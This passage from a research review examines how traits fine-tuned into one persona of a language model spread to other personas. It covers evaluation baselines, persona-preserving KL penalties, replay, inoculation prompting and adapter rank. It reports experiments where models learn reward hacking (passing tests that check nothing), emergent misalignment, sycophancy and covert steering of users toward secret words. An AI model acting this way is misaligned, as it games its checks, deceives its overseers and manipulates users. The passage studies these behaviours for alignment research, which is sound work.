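Over all 12 cells, the rank correlation is 0.90. The predictor distinguishes the consultant, whose traits spread widely, from the smuggler, whose traits hardly spread at all, but it ranks the targets within each row no better than chance. Replacing every prediction with its row's actual mean would raise the overall correlation to 0.95, even though every target in a row would then have the same prediction. So a researcher should compute the correlation separately for each source, average the results and report them beside the overall figure.

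Drug researchers have found the same problem in tables of drugs and cell lines. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* reports that about half of the models in its benchmark did not significantly beat a predictor that used only the average effects of each drug and each cell line. *How to predict effective drug combinations* describes a model whose errors were fairly small overall but whose predictions were almost useless for comparing one drug's effects on different cell lines, with a correlation of 0.04 in one version. It adds that researchers often don't check for this.

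Some predictors still work when the models being compared are similar. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) introduces a measure of which pairs of pre-trained models can be made to work together. On one image-to-text task, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the results. Simple facts about the models could explain much of that, since the difference in how they were pre-trained already gave a correlation of −0.60. But among pairs whose vision models came from the same family, the measure's median correlation was still 0.80.

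### Baselines and significance for a persona matrix

Comparing a predictor with the row mean can show that its overall score is inflated. Within rows, the column mean is a harder baseline to beat. It is the average amount each target inherited from the other sources. If traits spread only through a part that all personas share, no similarity measure should beat the column mean by much. A predictor that beats it by a wide margin is therefore evidence that the particular pairing of source and target matters.

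Two other baselines need only one number per target. One is the target's starting rate, which can predict percentage-point rises unrelated to similarity. The other is the target's distance from the default persona, which may play the role that refusal plays for values. A more elaborate predictor should improve on what this distance alone predicts.

A fair test hides whole rows from the predictor and computes each column mean from the remaining sources. Hiding only scattered cells makes the test too easy, because the predictor can use the rest of a row to estimate how widely that source's traits spread, and a lab that hasn't yet trained the tutor has no data from the tutor's row.

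Ordinary significance tests don't work on such a matrix, because cells in the same row come from the same training run and cells in the same column share a target. With 49 trained values and 66 measured ones, there are 3,185 cells off the diagonal. If these were independent, even a correlation of 0.05, like that of the description embeddings, would be almost three standard errors from zero. With so few training runs, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

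A permutation test deals with this by shuffling the personas' names in the predictor's matrix, moving each persona's row and column together, and recomputing the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a random assignment of names scores as well as the real one. The score should be the average correlation within rows. Otherwise, a predictor that captures only how widely each source persona's behaviour spreads could pass. The test also needs enough personas. Four can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.04, while seven allow 5,040 arrangements.

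Individual rows are uncertain even in a large matrix. With 15 targets, a row's rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 from chance alone, so a predictor that seems to work for the tutor and fail for the pirate may be equally good for both.

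## Training choices that change which personas inherit

How much of a trait passes from one persona to another can depend on how the lab trains the source, as well as on the pair. Zhao and colleagues kept the source persona, training examples and test prompts the same, added one term to the training objective, and got very different results. Persona vectors and text embeddings can't predict this difference because they give the same forecast for a pair however the lab trains the source.

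### Holding the default persona in place

Their method, persona-preserving regularization, trains the source persona while penalising any change in the default persona. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

loss = −ln p(example answer, under the source prompt) + KL(f₀ ‖ f, under the default prompt)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. f₀ is the model before fine-tuning and f is the model being fine-tuned, so the second term grows if the default persona starts to answer differently. A variant called replay samples answers from the original model with no added system prompt and mixes them into the training data.

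The researchers trained goblins and reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which both traits spread widely. Each cell gives the trait's rate under that prompt, then its average rate under the others:

| Model and trait | Ordinary training | With KL penalty | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% | 62.7% / 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
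| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% | 64.7% / 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

The source persona kept the trait and the others mostly lost it. The goblin test used more than fifteen other prompts, ranging from a noir detective to a secretary, and the default was only one of them, so most of the drop in the trait came from personas that training did not penalise directly. This fits the Persona Hierarchy Model. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the model was trained on two contexts with different behaviour and learned to tie the trait to the wording of one of them.

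Distance from the default can't predict these results, because the source persona's distance before training is the same in all three columns. The penalty also removed the pattern that distance had seemed to explain in the experiment with risky financial advice and four unusual prompts. With the penalty, narrowness was between 56.6 and 65.4 points for all four prompts, and the session number prompt went from the lowest narrowness to the highest.

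The toy model with four personas shows how this can happen. Suppose B is the default persona and the penalty is strong enough to keep its log-odds fixed. Training then has to raise A's log-odds without moving B's, and it does so mainly through the second weight, which only A uses. These are the changes in log-odds when training raises A's by 5:

| Persona | Features | Ordinary training | With B held fixed |
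|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B (default) | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| C | (0.5, 0, 2) | 1 | −3.9 |
| D | (4, 0, 4) | 8 | −4.4 |

C and D now lose the trait, and D goes from the strongest inheritor to the weakest, although the personas themselves have not changed. Training still raises the first weight a little, but it also lowers the third weight just enough to cancel the effect on B. C and D depend more on the third weight, relative to the first, than B does, so for them the fall outweighs the rise.

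A gradient-based predictor that used only the starting weights would miss the effect of the KL penalty. Before training, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The penalty affects training only once the default persona has changed.

### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues also applied the penalty in their reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen3-4B. The flawed scoring accepted any programming solution whose own test function ran without an error, so a solution could earn full marks with a test that checked nothing. They compared the penalty with the usual KL penalty, which discourages change under the training prompt itself, and with inoculation prompting, which here meant training under a prompt that described the flaw and told the model to exploit it.

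| Training | Accuracy, average of four prompts | Reward hacking, lowest to highest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42% to 55% |
| Usual KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23% to 45% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

Only the persona-preserving penalty both stopped the hacking and kept the accuracy gain, though that gain is under 5 points and the standard deviations for single prompts reach 6. Changing the penalty's weight had little effect on hacking, which stayed at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts even at a fifth of the weight used here. Much larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

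This is weaker evidence about inheritance than the fine-tuning results, because the source persona didn't learn to hack either. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can only reward exploits the model tries, and that the penalty makes it less likely to try them. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the behaviour in every example, so the source persona learns it despite the penalty, which can then confine the trait to that persona.

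### Several personas in one training run

The success of replay suggests that a few examples of how another persona behaves can limit inheritance. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar finding about how a model describes people. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the riskier option in multiple-choice questions, then asked it about attitudes to risk. The model described itself as risk-seeking, but it described other people that way too, including an invented "friend Lucy" it had no information about.

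They then doubled the dataset by adding the same questions about six other people, such as Scarlett Johansson and "my friend Janet", with the answers that the original GPT-4o gave for them. After this training, the model still described itself as risk-seeking, though slightly less so, and its descriptions of the six people returned almost to normal. So did its descriptions of six people who weren't in the training data, including Freddie Mercury and a family doctor. A few descriptions moved the other way, like C and D in the toy model. For example, the model rated "my supervisor Vikrant" as less fond of risk after it had learned to seek risk itself.

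Betley and colleagues asked the model about these people but never had it play them, so their result is more about the model's beliefs about characters than its behaviour in character. It agrees with the replay results on the main point, that examples from a few personas can protect others absent from the training data. It also supports the earlier suspicion about *Story Imprinting*, whose stories with rival characters supplied counterexamples that most training data lacks.

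One model can also learn two conflicting habits at once. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to steer conversations to get the user to say a secret word. The word was "bark" when there was no system prompt, and "ring" when the prompt told the model to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", a made-up name. For other models, the words were swapped. When asked which word each persona was trying to get the user to say, the models usually answered correctly. An inheritance matrix has one source persona per row, so it can't represent a run that trains two. Adding the two personas' rows together would probably predict the result badly, because each set of examples also teaches the model where the other habit doesn't apply.

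### Asking for the trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the researcher adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction for testing. The method needs no examples from other personas. In the main example in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

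Asking for a trait in the training prompt can stop the model from learning it. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The one-step formula leads to the same conclusion, because the effect on every target persona includes the factor 1 − P, where P is the trait's rate under the training prompt. Suppose a tutor flatters in 5% of responses, but in 95% when the prompt also says to flatter. The instruction then lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.05. Raising the flattery rate to 99% takes an increase of about 7.5 in log-odds without the instruction and 1.7 with it, so there is much less change to pass on to other personas.

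If this is right, prompts that draw out more of the trait before training should inoculate better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. The correlation was 0.90 for a spurious pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for sycophancy about arithmetic and for reward hacking in the model Mixtral.

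There were exceptions in both directions. In the base version of Qwen 2, none of the inoculation prompts produced any reward hacking before training, yet all of them reduced it afterwards. Three other prompts drew out a lot of sycophancy but inoculated poorly against it. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The factor 1 − P is probably part of the explanation, but a lab couldn't rely on it to choose between two similar prompts.

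Distance from the default persona could also explain some successes. Tan and colleagues found that "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which describes a character far from a helpful assistant, greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. But distance doesn't easily explain two of their other results. On the insecure-code data, a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error reduced emergent misalignment, while a nearly identical prompt without the error had no effect. Both prompts describe an otherwise helpful coding assistant, so they are probably about equally far from the default.

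In the other result, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. Whether a prompt works therefore depends on what the model already does under it, which may be impossible to tell from the prompt's text.

How well inoculation works varies by model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured how far an unwanted trait leaked into ordinary prompts on a sports task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inoculation cut leakage from 0.89 to 0.29 in a Qwen model and from 0.77 to 0.19 in a Gemma model, but leakage in an OLMo model was still 0.42 with inoculation. Inoculation also works less well when some examples of the trait lack the inoculation prompt, because those examples train the trait as usual. *Don't Inoculate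 Everything* (2026) reports that such omissions raised leakage at every error rate tested, while adding the prompt to clean examples by mistake made little difference.

This may help explain the weak result in the reinforcement learning comparison, where models still hacked in 23% to 45% of responses, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points. The 1 − P argument requires a prompt that produces the trait from the start. If Qwen3-4B rarely managed the exploit at first, even when told to use it, then training had to teach it how, and that skill could spread. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their successes don't show that inoculation should work as well with reinforcement learning.

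### Prompts that bring the trait back

Inoculation can hide a trait from standard tests without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" still made inoculated models broadly misaligned, although it contains no instruction to be broadly misaligned and wasn't in the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models even under some benign system prompts. A trait's average rate across many prompts can therefore fall sharply while a few personas still inherit it strongly.

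It may be possible to predict which prompts bring back a behaviour suppressed by inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared models' activations just before the response. Test prompts whose activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt brought back more of the behaviour, and activation similarity predicted this better than text similarity did. This is close to ranking the targets in one row of the inheritance matrix, with the inoculation prompt as the source. However, an inoculation prompt asks for the trait, so a test prompt may resemble it partly because it also encourages the trait. A fair test would check whether similarity still predicts the effect after accounting for how often each test prompt produced the behaviour before training.

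The wording of a persona's prompt can also matter more than its meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts used in training placed the model in an environment labelled with a made-up "quarantine" token. On questions like those in training, the misalignment score was 0.21 with no cue, 0.38 when the test prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. The behaviour often still appeared when the test prompt negated the inoculation prompt. A persona described as "not in quarantine" might therefore inherit more than one whose prompt never mentions quarantine, though the strength of these effects varied widely between training runs.

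Software can add a training prompt that nobody chose. In a small 2026 project, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a control, on 10,000 conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. As with the 32-billion-parameter version, the software automatically added the "You are Qwen" system prompt to every training example. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to 5.0% of test questions with this prompt and 2.1% with "You are a helpful assistant" alone. The original model gave no misaligned answers under either prompt.

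Two more training runs showed similar gaps, of 3.7 and 4.2 points. The effect is small, and some of it comes from discarding incoherent answers, which were more common with the Qwen prompt. Counting every answer reduces the first run's gap from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Three of the 26 questions account for nearly half of the first run's gap. It isn't clear why helpful conversations caused any misalignment, though some of them included poor answers from an older model. But the original model treated the two prompts alike, so fine-tuning created the gap. A researcher who assumed this run had no system prompt would have misidentified the source persona.

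### Which layers training changes

Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the amount of data, weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) and LoRA rank, although they measured spread between topics and not between personas. Most of these choices moved the models along the same probit line. Models trained more gently gave bad advice on new topics less often, mainly because they had learned less on the trained topic.

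They also tested the line by fitting it to four models and using it to predict the fifth model's rate on the new topic from its rate on the trained topic. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice scored below zero. The worst was for OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the rates hardly varied, so even modest errors gave a very low R².

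For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three in all ten pairs of topics. For the line from medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. If both kinds of run gave 10% bad do-it-yourself advice when 50% of medical advice was bad, raising the medical rate to 98% would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 30% with the last three layers and 50% with the first three.

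A comparison without fitted lines supports this. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs with nearly equal rates on the trained topic. When that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers produced unsafe advice on new topics less often in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. At low rates, the difference was small. A stricter judge from earlier work found far fewer unsafe answers overall, but training the last layers still gave the flatter line.

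Sycophancy was about as common on a new topic as on the trained one, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. Another possible reason is that the test questions resemble the training examples. In both the legal and medical examples, a user gives a name, states a mistaken belief and gets enthusiastic agreement. If the test questions on other topics follow the same pattern, the model can respond to the pattern and ignore the topic. The tests would then differ little from the training data, so there would be little generalisation for the choice of layers to limit.

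None of this shows what training the last layers would do to personas. It might reduce spread between topics while affecting every persona equally, because the layers that change are active under every system prompt. No single probit line can hold for personas under every training method. With the KL penalty, the goblin rate under the source prompt rose from 56% to 61% while the average under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, and a rising line can't pass through both results. All the topic experiments trained on bad answers alone, which may be one reason their line looks so stable.

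The choice of layer also matters for predictors that use trait vectors. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding a trait vector at the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope from training kept falling from the first layers to the last. So the layer where a vector steers best may not be the layer where training spreads the trait furthest. Liu and colleagues used the best steering layer for their gradients.

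### Adapter rank and a shared direction

LoRA rank made little difference in the topic experiments. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice, the slopes with LoRA and with full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. But Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found a large effect when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and asked it general questions:

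| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |

The last column compares the average shift in the model's activations with a trait vector for misalignment. In full fine-tuning, the shift pointed slightly away from the vector (−0.10) and misalignment stayed below 1%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little freedom to build a separate solution for insecure code, so training strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. They think a larger adapter can learn the narrow task without strengthening that tendency. Insecure code was, if anything, more common at rank 64, so the smaller adapters had not learned the coding task better.

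The two studies used different model sizes and training data, which may explain their different results on rank. Drake and Eberstadt found no effect of rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2%, and Mukherjee and colleagues tested rank at 14 billion. Bad medical advice made the 32-billion model misaligned in about 22% of answers even with full fine-tuning, so training all the weights didn't confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. Rank may matter only when a large model is trained on a narrow task that it can learn without becoming broadly misaligned. Both studies measure how broadly bad behaviour spreads to new questions, and neither tests whether low rank also makes prompted personas inherit more of it.

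The direction of a trait vector is also an unreliable guide to spread. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model's activations away from the misalignment vector during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. A predictor that assumes that movement along a trait vector causes spread would have predicted a decrease.

### What a predictor needs besides the two personas

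A gradient-based predictor can account for several of these choices. The lab should compute the source gradient over every example in the run, including normal answers from other personas, using the exact prompt that the software will insert. It should also set the gradient to zero for every weight that training will freeze. The predictor then needs no separate correction for the effect of an inoculation prompt on 1 − P, because the gradient of the training answers already includes it.

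Other choices take effect only after training has begun. A KL penalty has no gradient at the starting weights, and a larger adapter may take many steps to form a separate solution. In reinforcement learning, the model may not discover the exploit until partway through, so a lab can't use samples from the starting model to predict which way discovering it will shift the other personas. In these cases the lab would need a short trial run with the real objective and adapter, or results from earlier runs of the same kind.

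Persona vectors and text embeddings don't account for these training choices. A lab could still use them to rank personas by how likely they are to inherit a behaviour, but it would have to fit the relation between similarity and inheritance separately for each training method. If it fitted that relation on ordinary fine-tuning, it would predict that the goblin behaviour trained into the helpful assistant spreads widely to other personas. With replay in the training data, that prediction would be wrong by about 35 percentage points.
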